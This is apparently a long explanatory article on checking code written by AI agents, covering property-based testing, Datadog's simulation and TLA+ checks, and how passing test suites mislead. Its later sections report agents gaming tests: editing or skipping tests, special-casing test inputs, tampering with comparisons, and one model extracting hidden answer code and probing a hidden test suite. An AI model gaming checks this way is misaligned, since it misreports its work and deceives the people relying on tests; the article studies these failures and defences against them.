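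Coding agents make much of this work easier. An agent can search a manual for rules and write a tedious generator in a few minutes. Benjamin Pierce, who co-wrote the Jane Street study, now sees properties as a way to give agents instructions. In his lecture slides, *Properties for the People* (2026), he argues that ordinary language is too imprecise to specify a program well, whereas the computer can run a property against whatever code the agent produces.

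### From a written requirement to a test

Kiro, Amazon's coding environment, builds properties from requirements. Before writing any code, its agent works with the developer to write a specification in which every requirement follows the pattern "when something happens, the system shall do something." A requirement in this form is often almost a property already.

Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses a traffic-light simulator as its example. One requirement is that two directions never have a green light at the same time. Kiro turns this into the property that, for any sequence of light changes, emergency activations and timing updates, at most one direction is green at every point. It then writes a Hypothesis test with a generator that builds such sequences. Kiro links the property to the requirement, the task of writing the test, and the test itself, so a developer can check whether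 they match.

Kiro first works out which requirements it can check with property tests, according to its *Correctness with Property-based tests*. Example tests may work better for requirements that depend on outside services or unpredictable behaviour. Running the property tests is optional by default.

When a test fails, the agent receives the shrunk counterexample. In one of Kiro's examples, a function that combines two sets stored as search trees failed on a pair of trees that was large and hard to interpret. Hypothesis reduced the pair to two trees that each contained only the number 0, which showed that the function mishandled duplicates. Kiro may repair such a fault itself. If the code disagrees with the specification but may be right, or looks wrong in some deeper way, Kiro has the developer decide whether to change the code, the specification or the test.

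The shop could face this decision over `apply_credit`. Suppose the code and the test both store amounts as ordinary fractional numbers, which computers represent slightly inexactly. For an invoice of 100.10 and a credit of 0.10, Python calculates the fall in the invoice as 0.09999999999999432, so the test of the rule on equal falls fails. The team could allow a small rounding error in the test or change the code to count in whole cents. The failing test doesn't show which fix is right, but a shop that has to reconcile its accounts would probably prefer cents.

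When fixing a bug, Kiro also involves the developer before it writes any code or tests. It presents the condition under which the bug occurs, the property the repaired code should satisfy, and its guess at the cause. It then writes tests and runs them on the unrepaired code. If they pass, or fail for a different reason than Kiro predicted, it drops the guess and analyses the bug again.

A test generated from a requirement is only as good as the requirement. The shop's engineer might write, "When a customer applies store credit, the system shall reduce the invoice and the credit by the same amount, and neither shall fall below zero." Kiro could faithfully turn this into rules 1 and 2, but the function that does nothing would still pass, and the display would show the requirement as tested. The Kiro team warns that a property can be too weak and pass while the behaviour is still wrong. It also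 claims that property-based testing finds more bugs than example tests, but its post supports this with worked examples rather than measurements.

### An agent that looks for its own properties

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave an agent existing code without a list of requirements. The agent, a long prompt for Claude Code, reads a module's code and documentation, and looks at how other code calls the module to learn which inputs it is meant to accept. It then proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests for them and runs the tests. The prompt allows only properties that are stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses it.

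When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether it has found a bug or made a mistake in the test. If the test is wrong, the agent fixes it and tries again. It also has to check that a passing test is meaningful. In one run, it noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors, so the test couldn't fail. After it removed that code, the test failed and exposed a real bug.

The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. The model then scored the reports, and the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 from the top-scoring 80% by hand. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval: 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. With an improved scoring guide, 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports were valid, which suggests that a model can sort its own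 reports fairly well, although 21 is a small number.

The model fees came to $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Dividing by the share of reports that were valid, Maaz and colleagues estimated that each valid bug cost $9.93. They call this an upper bound, since developers who know their own code could point the agent at better targets. But they applied the success rate from a sample that excluded the lowest-scoring reports to all 984, and they left out the cost of human review. In a later phase, the team paid three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each bug, and then checked the bugs again before filing anything. Review on that scale costs far more than ten dollars a bug. Only 32% of reports described bugs worth reporting, so each of those cost about $17 in model fees alone.

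Maaz and colleagues initially picked five interesting bugs to report and included patches for four of them. The maintainers merged three of the patches. One fixed a function in the numerical library NumPy that sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that can't produce them. The agent's suggested fix was wrong, so the researchers had to write another. Another merged patch fixed a function that should split a dictionary into pieces but kept returning the first piece. The agent found that bug by testing whether the pieces could be put back together.

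The fifth report was a mistake. The agent expected a function called `easter()` to return a Sunday, but for some input years it returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. They agreed the behaviour was confusing. The researchers conclude that when code relies on an unwritten assumption, only its maintainers can decide what the right property is.

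### How well agents write these tests

Naziri and colleagues tested the same agent a year later with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included databases, compilers and system software. They filed 180 bug reports. The maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones.

Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. In the others, the program ran normally but gave a wrong result, which a test can detect only if it contains a rule about the correct result. To test cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the scheduling rules in cronie's manual and compared the model's output with cronie's. For a job due every second day starting on Sunday, cronie incorrectly listed midnight on Monday as well.

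The low rejection rate depends on heavy filtering. An AI agent first discarded failures that it considered false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Of 30 unfiltered failures they took from another part of the study, only 9 were real faults. Most of the others came from tests with wrong expectations. A team that let every newly written property test block a merge could therefore spend much of its time repairing tests. The share of failures that are real faults might be higher in new agent-written code than in mature programs like these, but the study doesn't measure that.

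Missed bugs are harder to see than false alarms, so *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured them by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' existing tests didn't catch these bugs, and ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger them. Agents had to read the documentation to find the rules that the bugs broke. When the prompt told them to write property-based tests, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs, and the newer Opus 4.8 found 81.2%.

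When asked only for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after the first one. Nearly all the improvement over that result came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification. Adding a list of property types made almost no difference for this model, although it helped some others. Instruction files made little difference in the studies of ordinary coding tasks, but here a short instruction about the goal doubled the share of bugs found.

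When agents writing property-based tests missed a bug, the cause was often the generator. In 31% of the misses that Jing and colleagues examined, the agent had set Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, the range of values was wrong. An agent testing `apply_credit` might assume that a credit never exceeds an invoice and discard every pair in which it does. All three rules would then pass on the version that returns (-30, 0), however long the test ran.

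Property tests may also add little where a team already has good example tests. One way to compare them is mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults, called mutants, in the code and counts how many the tests detect. *Teralizer* (2025) illustrates this with a function that returns the absolute value of a number. A test of zero alone will miss a mutant that is correct only for zero, while a property test that tries many numbers will find it. In practice, the example tests may also include a positive number, which would find it too. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) compared both kinds of test on four modules with 366 mutants, and the property tests detected only three that the existing example tests had missed. Each property test detected between 6 and 33 times as many mutants as each example test, so a team with no tests could get similar protection from far fewer of them by writing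 property tests. However, four modules are too few to generalise from.

### What a person still has to supply

Agents get most of the properties they test from documentation. In a sample of 500 tests by the agent that Naziri and colleagues studied, the property came from documentation in 78% of cases (weighted to represent all the agent's tests) and from code in 14%. This works well for PostgreSQL, which has a thorough manual, but a company's internal billing code may have only a few comments and a colleague who remembers why it works as it does.

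If the code is the only source, an agent can't tell intended behaviour from a mistake. It may write a property that the faulty code satisfies, and the test will then enforce the mistake. Pierce accepts that AI tools can help translate requirements into properties, but insists that they shouldn't write specifications "all by themselves". Someone who knows the business has to confirm that the rules are right and that together they rule out useless implementations, such as a credit function that does nothing. For `apply_credit`, that means reading three short rules, which is much less work than reading the code and all its tests.

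A person may also have to say which inputs matter. The shop has two discount codes, "WELCOME" for new customers and "welcome" for staff. A sensible property is that entering one active code never gives the discount of another. But if the generator makes up random seven-letter codes, the chance that two of them differ only in case is below one in eight billion, so the test will almost always pass despite the faulty comparison. The generator has to take a code and change its case deliberately. An agent might think of this while working on upper and lower case, but an engineer who remembers the staff discount would know to ask for it.

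## Can automated checks replace reading the code of a whole system?

For a function as small as `apply_credit`, a person can read three rules instead of the code. A database is harder to check because it may run on several machines, and its worst faults may appear only when a disk fails or two requests arrive together. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had coding agents write two such systems and relied more on automated checks than on code review to establish that they worked. One, redis-rust, copies the behaviour of Redis, which keeps data in memory for fast access. The other, Helix, does the same job as Kafka, which carries streams of messages between services. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes how the team arrived at its checks.

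### How the checks on redis-rust grew

A single agent, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, produced a working server after a few hours of discussing the design. The code compiled and passed its tests, but its error messages differed from Redis's in ways that looked reasonable, and many other details were wrong in ways the team couldn't yet detect. So the engineers added checks one at a time, each after the existing checks had missed something.

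The first test ran a reference model, a simple table of keys and values, alongside the server and compared their responses after every operation. If a client stores 5 under "stock" and then adds 2, the model and the server should both return 7. This caught basic errors, but it couldn't exercise code whose behaviour depends on timing.

Suppose the online shop runs on two servers, and a customer with 30 in store credit pays for two orders of 30 at the same moment. Each server reads the credit and then writes the new amount. If both read before either writes, both read 30 and the customer spends the same credit twice, even though each call to `apply_credit` satisfies all three of its rules. The four steps can happen in six orders, and four of these allow the double payment. In practice the two requests rarely overlap so closely, so an engineer who has seen the fault once may be unable to reproduce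 it.

Deterministic simulation testing (DST) makes such failures repeatable. A test program runs the system's real code with a simulated clock, network and disk. It uses a number, called the seed, to determine everything that would otherwise be left to chance, such as which message arrives first or which disk write fails. The same seed always gives the same run, so an engineer or an agent can replay a failure as often as necessary. Because the clock is simulated, a ten-minute timeout can pass in an instant.

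The databases FoundationDB and TigerBeetle popularised the method. It works only if the test program controls every source of chance, which takes some effort. *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust*, by the data-streaming company S2, explains that Rust's hash maps, a common way to store data under keys, are randomised to protect against attacks. S2's engineers could fix the random seed in their own code, but the outside libraries they used also had hash maps.

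### Checking every state of a model

A simulation reveals a fault only if it includes a check for wrong behaviour, so the redis-rust team needed invariants for how servers copy data to each other. The engineers wrote these in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing system designs. A TLA+ specification lists the system's variables, the actions that can change them, and the properties that must hold. In the shop example, the variables would be the credit, the amount each server has read and the total paid with credit. The actions would be reading and writing, and the invariant would be that customers never spend more credit than they had.

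A model checker starts from the initial state and tries every possible action until it has visited every state it can reach. It would find the double payment without relying on chance, whereas DST finds it only if one of its seeds produces it.

Datadog used this technique before it had coding agents to help. Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim (2024), in *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing*, describe a TLA+ model of Courier, the company's message queue. The main property they checked was that Courier never loses a message. The number of messages sent eventually had to equal the number that receivers had processed and deleted plus the number that Courier had set aside after repeated failed deliveries. The model checker visited 5,515,710 distinct states and found no violation.

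The number of states grows very quickly with each added detail, so Parthiban and colleagues left much of the implementation out of their model. They warn that a model can validate a design but not the code that implements it. They still found bugs when they compared Courier's code with the model, including a class of bugs in its handling of conflicting database transactions, handling that the model had simplified away.

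Other tools check the code itself. The redis-rust server uses data structures that several servers can change independently and merge later. The order in which copies are merged must never affect the result. The team checked such properties with Kani, a verification tool for Rust. Kani turns the code and the property into a logical formula and searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds none, the result is a bounded proof, which covers all inputs up to a chosen size, such as lists of up to four elements, but not larger ones.

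The team then tested whole clusters of one, three and five servers for linearizability, the property that every operation appears to take effect at one instant between its request and its response. A client that reads a value after a write has finished must therefore get the new value or a later one. Redis's own test suite checked the commands the server supported.

The last check was shadow traffic, a copy of real requests that lets a team observe a new system without depending on its answers. Datadog gave a redis-rust cluster the same workload as a Redis 8.4 cluster in its internal caching system. Response times were close, but redis-rust used eight times as much memory, partly because it reserved 4 MB of buffers at startup to do well on a benchmark. Tests of the server's answers could not detect this, because a server can answer correctly and still waste memory. The agent then used the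 measurements to make three optimisations that cut memory use by 87%, to about the level of Redis.

### Rules first for Helix

Helix's engineers stated the main rules before several agents, mostly Claude Code and Codex, designed and wrote the parts. The agents weren't allowed to decide when a message counts as safely stored, when consumers may read it, or what should happen after a crash between the two. To write these rules, Datadog could draw on more than a decade of experience running Kafka. Keles and colleagues rank their checks by run time and by the confidence each gives.

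| Check | Time | Confidence, in Datadog's terms |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ specification | 2 minutes to read | understanding |
| DST | about 5 seconds | high |
| Model checking with Stateright, a Rust tool | 30–60 seconds | proof |
| Bounded verification with Kani | about 60 seconds | bounded proof |
| Measurements from running systems, and benchmarks | seconds to minutes | ground truth |

Model checking proves properties only of the model, and only at the size the team has chosen. Measurements show how the system actually behaved, but only for the traffic it received. The team first runs the check that could expose a given mistake with the least effort, and moves to stronger checks when it needs more certainty.

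All of these checks share the same invariants. One of Helix's is that consumers must be able to read every message the system has acknowledged. Keles and colleagues describe the chain from document to monitor only in outline, but for this rule it could look like this:

1. An architecture decision record, a document in which engineers explain a design choice, states that Helix acknowledges a message once a majority of servers have stored it, and that consumers can read it from then on.
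2. An agent turns the record into a TLA+ specification with two sets of messages, `acked` and `readable`, and the invariant `acked ⊆ readable`.
3. A Rust function generated from the specification compares the two sets during model checking and DST, and fails the run if an acknowledged message is missing.
4. In staging, a production-like environment that customers don't depend on, a monitor compares the messages Helix acknowledges with those that consumers receive, and raises an alarm if a gap remains.

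Kafka deletes old messages after a set time, so the rule in the second step needs an exception that the record does not mention. Keles and colleagues value the specifications partly because writing them exposes such ambiguities early. The last step is weaker than the third, because a monitor that only counts messages would miss one with the wrong contents.

### The lost log segment

DST found a serious bug in Helix's write-ahead log, the file in which a storage system records each change before making it, so that it can recover from a crash. Helix wrote segments of this log from memory to disk, but it cleared a segment from memory before the disk had confirmed the write. This is harmless as long as the disk works, so an ordinary test passes.

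In one simulated run, deterministic simulation testing (DST) made a disk write fail. Helix never retried the segment, so the data was lost. The agent could use the run's seed to replay the same sequence and trace the broken invariant to the line responsible. The fix was copy-on-write, which changes a copy and keeps the original until the new version is safe. Keles and colleagues think that unit tests don't find such faults and that a reviewer might find them "on a good day".

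The team first required every component to pass with 500 seeds. If one seed in 10,000 reaches a fault, the probability that 500 runs will expose it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team later ran 10 million seeds across all components. Even if only a tenth of them exercised the faulty component, about a hundred would be expected to reach the fault. The engineers also made rare faults more likely to appear by lengthening the moments in which two operations can interfere with each other.

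Running more seeds won't reveal a fault that the simulator can't produce. The blog post *deterministic simulation testing* points out that the simulated disk and network are models. If a real network card reorders data in a way the model doesn't allow, the simulation will never test for it. FoundationDB's engineers kept testing on real clusters for this reason.

### Good results in staging

The agents then tuned Helix for speed, keeping a change only if the full DST suite still passed and the system ran faster. Helix reached about 93% of the disk's peak throughput. In staging, a three-server cluster handled about 10,000 messages a second from a stream that engineers use to study application performance. Sending a message to Helix took 22.2 ms, compared with 116 ms for the existing Kafka cluster.

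These are good results for code that the team didn't rely on reviewers to verify. But Keles and colleagues don't say whether the two clusters had the same hardware or the same amount of other work, so the fivefold difference may not be due to Helix alone. The stream is also small by Datadog's standards. Confluent's *How Datadog Runs Its Streaming Platform* reports that the company runs thousands of production Kafka clusters that handle petabytes of data a day.

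Both systems had run only in staging, and Datadog reports no independent audit, although outside testers do examine such systems. For example, Jepsen, a firm that specialises in testing distributed databases, describes in *Redis-Raft 1b3fbf6* how it built its own test suite for a new version of Redis before the general release. Datadog also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it sells the kind of monitoring it says agent-written software needs.

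In Anthropic's later customer story, *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code* (July 2026), Datadog's vice-president of engineering, Sesh Nalla, recalls that one person steering Claude Code had a fully functional system within a few days. Preparing it for production took several people much longer, and Datadog was still rolling it out.

### What people did, and whether they still need to read code

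People chose what to build, stated the invariants, strengthened the simulator, set measurable targets and approved changes to the architecture. One of Helix's largest speed gains followed a person's decision to restructure it as independent parts that exchange messages. The agents drafted designs, wrote components, fixed the failures DST found and proposed optimisations. In redis-rust, one of the agent's optimisations broke the linearizability test.

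Keles and colleagues estimate that making invariants explicit takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code. They say the effort is immediately worthwhile because every later attempt by the agent gets an objective pass or fail. They offer no measurements for either claim, though the effort could plausibly be worthwhile when an agent rewrites a component dozens of times.

They argue more broadly that code review no longer establishes whether a system is correct. A reviewer checks one change, while a new invariant also catches the same kind of mistake in every later change. They would keep review as a quick filter and have the reviewer read which invariants passed, how many seeds ran and what the measurements confirmed. They found improving the checks more valuable than spending the same time reading every agent-written change.

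They themselves raise the obvious objection that the checks may be wrong. If nobody has stated an important rule, every check can pass while the system misbehaves, and people will trust it because the checks passed. They reply that engineers can use measurements from production to find where the system's real behaviour differs from the model, then add the missing rule. The memory problem in redis-rust supports this. Nobody had set a limit on memory, but the comparison with Redis exposed the waste.

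That comparison worked because redis-rust had an original to match and because excess memory shows up on a chart. A monitor built from the same incomplete invariants as the tests will miss the same fault. Production measurements often reveal a mistake only after it has done damage. That is tolerable for a slow response but much less so for lost data. Shadow traffic avoids the damage but works best when an existing system provides the right answers to compare against.

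Both of Datadog's systems copy well-known software with established behaviour. So does burner-redis, a Redis-compatible library that an agent wrote almost entirely. Its developer admits in Prefect's *Agents Need Rails* to not reading the source. A team building a new product has no original to compare it with. If the shop started its first loyalty scheme, someone would have to decide what customers should pay before any test could check the amount.

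### Taking the person out of one function

Datadog has gone further where an existing program does define the right answer. In *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, Chen and Nalla describe a system that rewrites a function and puts faster versions into a running service without human approval. The service, Unicron, calculates totals and averages for customers' dashboards as data arrives.

The system first builds one customer's settings into the code. A language model then proposes faster versions over several rounds. In one test, with 100 queries that each selected a different service, the original function tried every filter on every data point. The new version built a lookup table at the start and then needed only one lookup per point. Throughput rose 270%, from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second, and it rose 541% in a second test. The team had scaled the service down to measure it under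 load.

The system tests each candidate on real messages that it has hidden from the optimiser, so that a candidate can't pass by memorising the expected output. The candidate's output must match the original's exactly. The service switches to the new code without restarting and runs it in a sandbox that restricts its access to the rest of the server.

Chen and Nalla say full autonomy is possible here because the function is narrow enough for a machine to check every property they care about. But some of those checks are stronger than others. Formal proofs cover the libraries that decode messages, while the rewritten function is judged by its output on the held-back traffic. If a rare kind of message doesn't appear in that traffic, a version that mishandles it can still go live.

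### Testing the specification itself

An incomplete rule is hard to notice because correct code satisfies it. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, look for such gaps by turning property-based testing on the specification. They divide a specification into a precondition, which says what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which says what outputs are acceptable. For an input *i* with intended output *o*, they ask three questions:

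- Does *i* satisfy the precondition? If it doesn't, the specification excludes an input that the program should handle, or the test case is unsuitable.
- Does the postcondition accept *o*? If it doesn't, the specification is too strong.
- Does the postcondition reject every other output? If it doesn't, the specification is too weak.

Suppose the shop had only the first two rules for store credit (neither result can be negative, and the invoice and credit must fall by the same amount). For an invoice of 100 and a credit of 30, the intended result is (70, 0), but (71, 1) also satisfies both rules because each amount falls by 29. One such example is enough to show that a rule is missing. The tool searches for these examples at random and by making small changes to the intended answer, since wrong answers that satisfy a specification tend to resemble right ones.

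Feng and Sergey tried this on two published collections of specifications that researchers use to test AI systems, and it flagged problems in 13 of 188 specifications in one and 18 of 104 in the other. One specification was for a program that finds the last position of a number in a list, or returns −1 if the number is absent. The specification also accepted −2, so a verifier could certify a program that returned it. The maintainers of both collections acknowledged the problems.

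The tests are also fast. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, report that the tests found the 13 problems in nine minutes, while an AI prover took about eight hours to compare specifications. The prover did find three more problems in that collection.

Testing also misses some errors. When Feng and colleagues had a language model write specifications for the same tasks, another model's review missed seven that were wrong or too strict, and testing caught two of those. Three of the other five wrongly restricted unusual cases that the test examples didn't include. The third question also depends on each input having a single right answer. Helix may deliver messages from different senders in more than one acceptable order, so a check on its specification would need a rule for which outputs count as equivalent.

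These collections contain small programming exercises. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for repairs to real codebases. The most common fault was that the specification wasn't faithful to the task, which was true of 42.5% of them. The models usually described each function correctly but covered too few of the functions that mattered. In a system like Helix, that would leave some components with sound invariants and others with none.

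Agents can sometimes supply a missing invariant. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026), a developer tested a tool based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a small program that uses etcd, a data store for distributed systems. The tool received the program's execution records but no properties to check. It wrote a TLA+ specification and an invariant, and the model checker found a violation that matched an open etcd bug report, filed after the model's training data ended. This is a single success reported by the tool's developer, who cautions that it's "less magical than that sounds".

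## When does a passing test suite mislead?

Datadog's engineers recognised that software can pass every check and still be wrong if nobody has stated an important rule. Tests can mislead a team in other ways too. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to let customers return goods "within 30 days", by which it means 30 days from delivery. Four things could go wrong:

1. The tests check too little. They try a return on day 10 and another on day 60, so code that allows 45 days passes.
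2. The agent misreads the request and writes the tests as well as the code. Both count the 30 days from the order date.
3. The agent gets around a test. When the test for day 30 fails, it marks the test as skipped, or writes code that gives the right answer only for the dates in the test.
4. A test is wrong. Someone wrote it when the limit was 14 days, so correct code fails and only code that breaks the new rule can pass.

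### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The projects' developers had already done these tasks and written tests that the model didn't see. Its changes passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but one of those got the main function wrong, and the others had problems such as missing documentation or formatting errors. METR put the average repair time for the four at 26 minutes, about a third of the time the developers had needed for a whole task.

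Claude's own tests were worse, leaving major parts of the task untested in 14 of the 15 changes. This shows that an agent's tests can be incomplete, but not how often they repeat the agent's misreading of the request. To count misreadings, a researcher would have to know what the requester meant.

METR's staff had not worked on the two projects, so their standards may have differed from the developers'. METR (2026) therefore had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 changes by five models, mixed with 47 changes by people. The maintainers didn't know which were which. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems in which a problem counts as solved when the agent's change passes a hidden set of tests.

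The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests don't normally check, so fewer than half of the passing changes must have been faulty.

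The agents had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, so the figure may be lower for current models. But the maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 merged pull requests in which agents claimed to have made software faster and had also changed a test. In 14 of them, the new code behaved differently from the old on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Only 18 of the 30 delivered the improvement they claimed. An ordinary test can't show that code has become faster, and only 11% of the 1,262 performance fixes in the wider study came with a performance test or benchmark.

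### Tests that an agent can pass only by cheating

A passing test doesn't show whether the agent solved the problem or got around the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed this uncertainty by altering tests so that they contradicted the written task. In one example, a correct function returns 2 but the altered test accepts only 3. They told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that passed must have broken these instructions.

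On problems adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short exercises with one wrong expected value, it passed 2.9% of the time. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that gave special answers to the test's inputs or interfered with how the test compared results.

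These tasks had no legitimate way to pass, so the percentages don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. They are more relevant to cases where an agent faces an incorrect test or a task it can't do. The models are also from 2025, and one might have expected a later model to cheat less.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it can complete half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

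| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust and adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions. A company that treats every passing CI run as finished work is in effect using the last row, usually without knowing how many of its runs involved cheating.

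### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description of at least 59.4% of the problems.

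In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose. An agent can make the improvement correctly and still fail because it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the task didn't describe. In one case, the developer had fixed three bugs in a single pull request, and the tests check all three although the task describes only one.

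These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only 1 of 27 problems. However, the maintainers were deciding whether to merge each change, so they could have rejected working code for its style, whereas OpenAI's reviewers were judging whether the tests would accept every correct solution.

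A pass on a flawed test can also mislead. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The test for one required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems, so each must have seen those problems in training.

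OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth of all tasks must be broken ones that these models passed.

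Companies don't choose their tests from public pull requests, so their rate of flawed tests may be quite different. But many of their tests also began as a check that one engineer wrote for one change. When an agent later rewrites that code, the test may reject a good result because a name or an internal step has changed.

### Putting tests out of the agent's reach

A team can prevent an agent from weakening tests by running the tests from a copy that the agent can't change. Zhong and colleagues tried two ways to do this. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems, presumably because they had less feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on ordinary problems. This worked for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it couldn't stop an agent from cheating in the code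 itself.

Hidden tests also have to stay hidden. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite. A team that hides tests therefore has to control what the agent's code can read while the tests run and what the agent gets back afterwards.

Giving the agent an acceptable way to give up can also help. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short exercises, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench problems. Repeated attempts made cheating slightly more common, so Stripe's rule that a minion gets one chance to repair failed tests may reduce cheating in addition to saving money.

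None of this helps if the agent has misunderstood the task. To catch that, the team needs tests by a separate author who works from the request, not the code. In METR's first study, the developers' tests rejected 11 of the 15 changes that Claude submitted. A second agent is cheaper than a developer, but it may not be independent enough. If the request says only that returns are accepted "within 30 days", two agents running on the same model could easily both count from the order date. A colleague who handles returns would know that the period starts at delivery.

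Teams can also require a person to review any change to tests or CI. GitHub advises reviewers to look for deleted or renamed tests, lower coverage thresholds and new conditions on CI steps. The shop could make a senior engineer the code owner for test and CI files, so branch protection blocks the merge until that engineer approves.

Reviewing every change that agents make to tests is a lot of work. Agents changed tests in 37% of the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, and many such changes are legitimate, since new behaviour needs new tests. A team could reasonably let agents add tests freely and have a person check only edits and deletions. However, someone who reviews only the test files won't see cheating in the application code. Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating, and the models caught 86% to 89% of it in short exercises but only 42% to 65% in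 the larger SWE-bench problems.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Many teams judge their tests by coverage, which counts a line of code as covered when a test executes it, even if the test doesn't check that the result is right. *Happiness U-Curve* (Kim, 2026) describes the coverage of some model-written property tests for AI compilers as misleading, because most of it came from error-handling code. Mutation testing, which counts how many planted faults the tests detect, is a more useful measure.

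Suppose a mutation testing tool plants 20 faults, one at a time, in the shop's code for returns and store credit, and the tests catch 12, for a score of 60%. An engineer or an agent then looks at the eight faults the tests missed.

- Four change the return limit from 30 days to 29, 31, 40 or 50. The tests only try day 10 and day 60, where all these versions give the same answer.
- One removes the check that the customer hasn't already returned the item. Another refunds the full price to customers who used a discount code. No test covers either case.
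- Two make no difference to what the program does. One of them changes `credit < invoice` to `credit <= invoice` in code that picks the smaller amount. When the amounts are equal, it doesn't matter which one the code picks.

No test can catch the last two, so a fair score leaves them out and is 12 out of 18, or 67%. Adding one test that checks that a return on day 30 is accepted, and another that checks that a return on day 31 is refused, catches all four faults in the 30-day limit. This raises the score to 16 out of 18, or 89%, and the team can use the two remaining faults to decide which tests to write next.

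Mutation testing can also reveal some cheating. If the agent's code returns special answers for the tests' inputs, the tests never run the rest of the code, so faults planted there survive. But mutation testing can't detect a misreading shared by the code and the tests. If both wrongly count from the order date, the tests could still catch every planted fault and score 100%. Mutation testing also won't find a wrong test, because the tool treats the existing code as correct and requires the tests to pass on it.

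Engineers have known about mutation testing since the 1970s. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) attributes the technique's limited use to tools that were slow and tied to one programming language. A tool may have to rerun the tests for every fault it inserts, and someone has to pick out the harmless faults. The firm has released two tools designed for agents to operate.

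### Meta's faults on request

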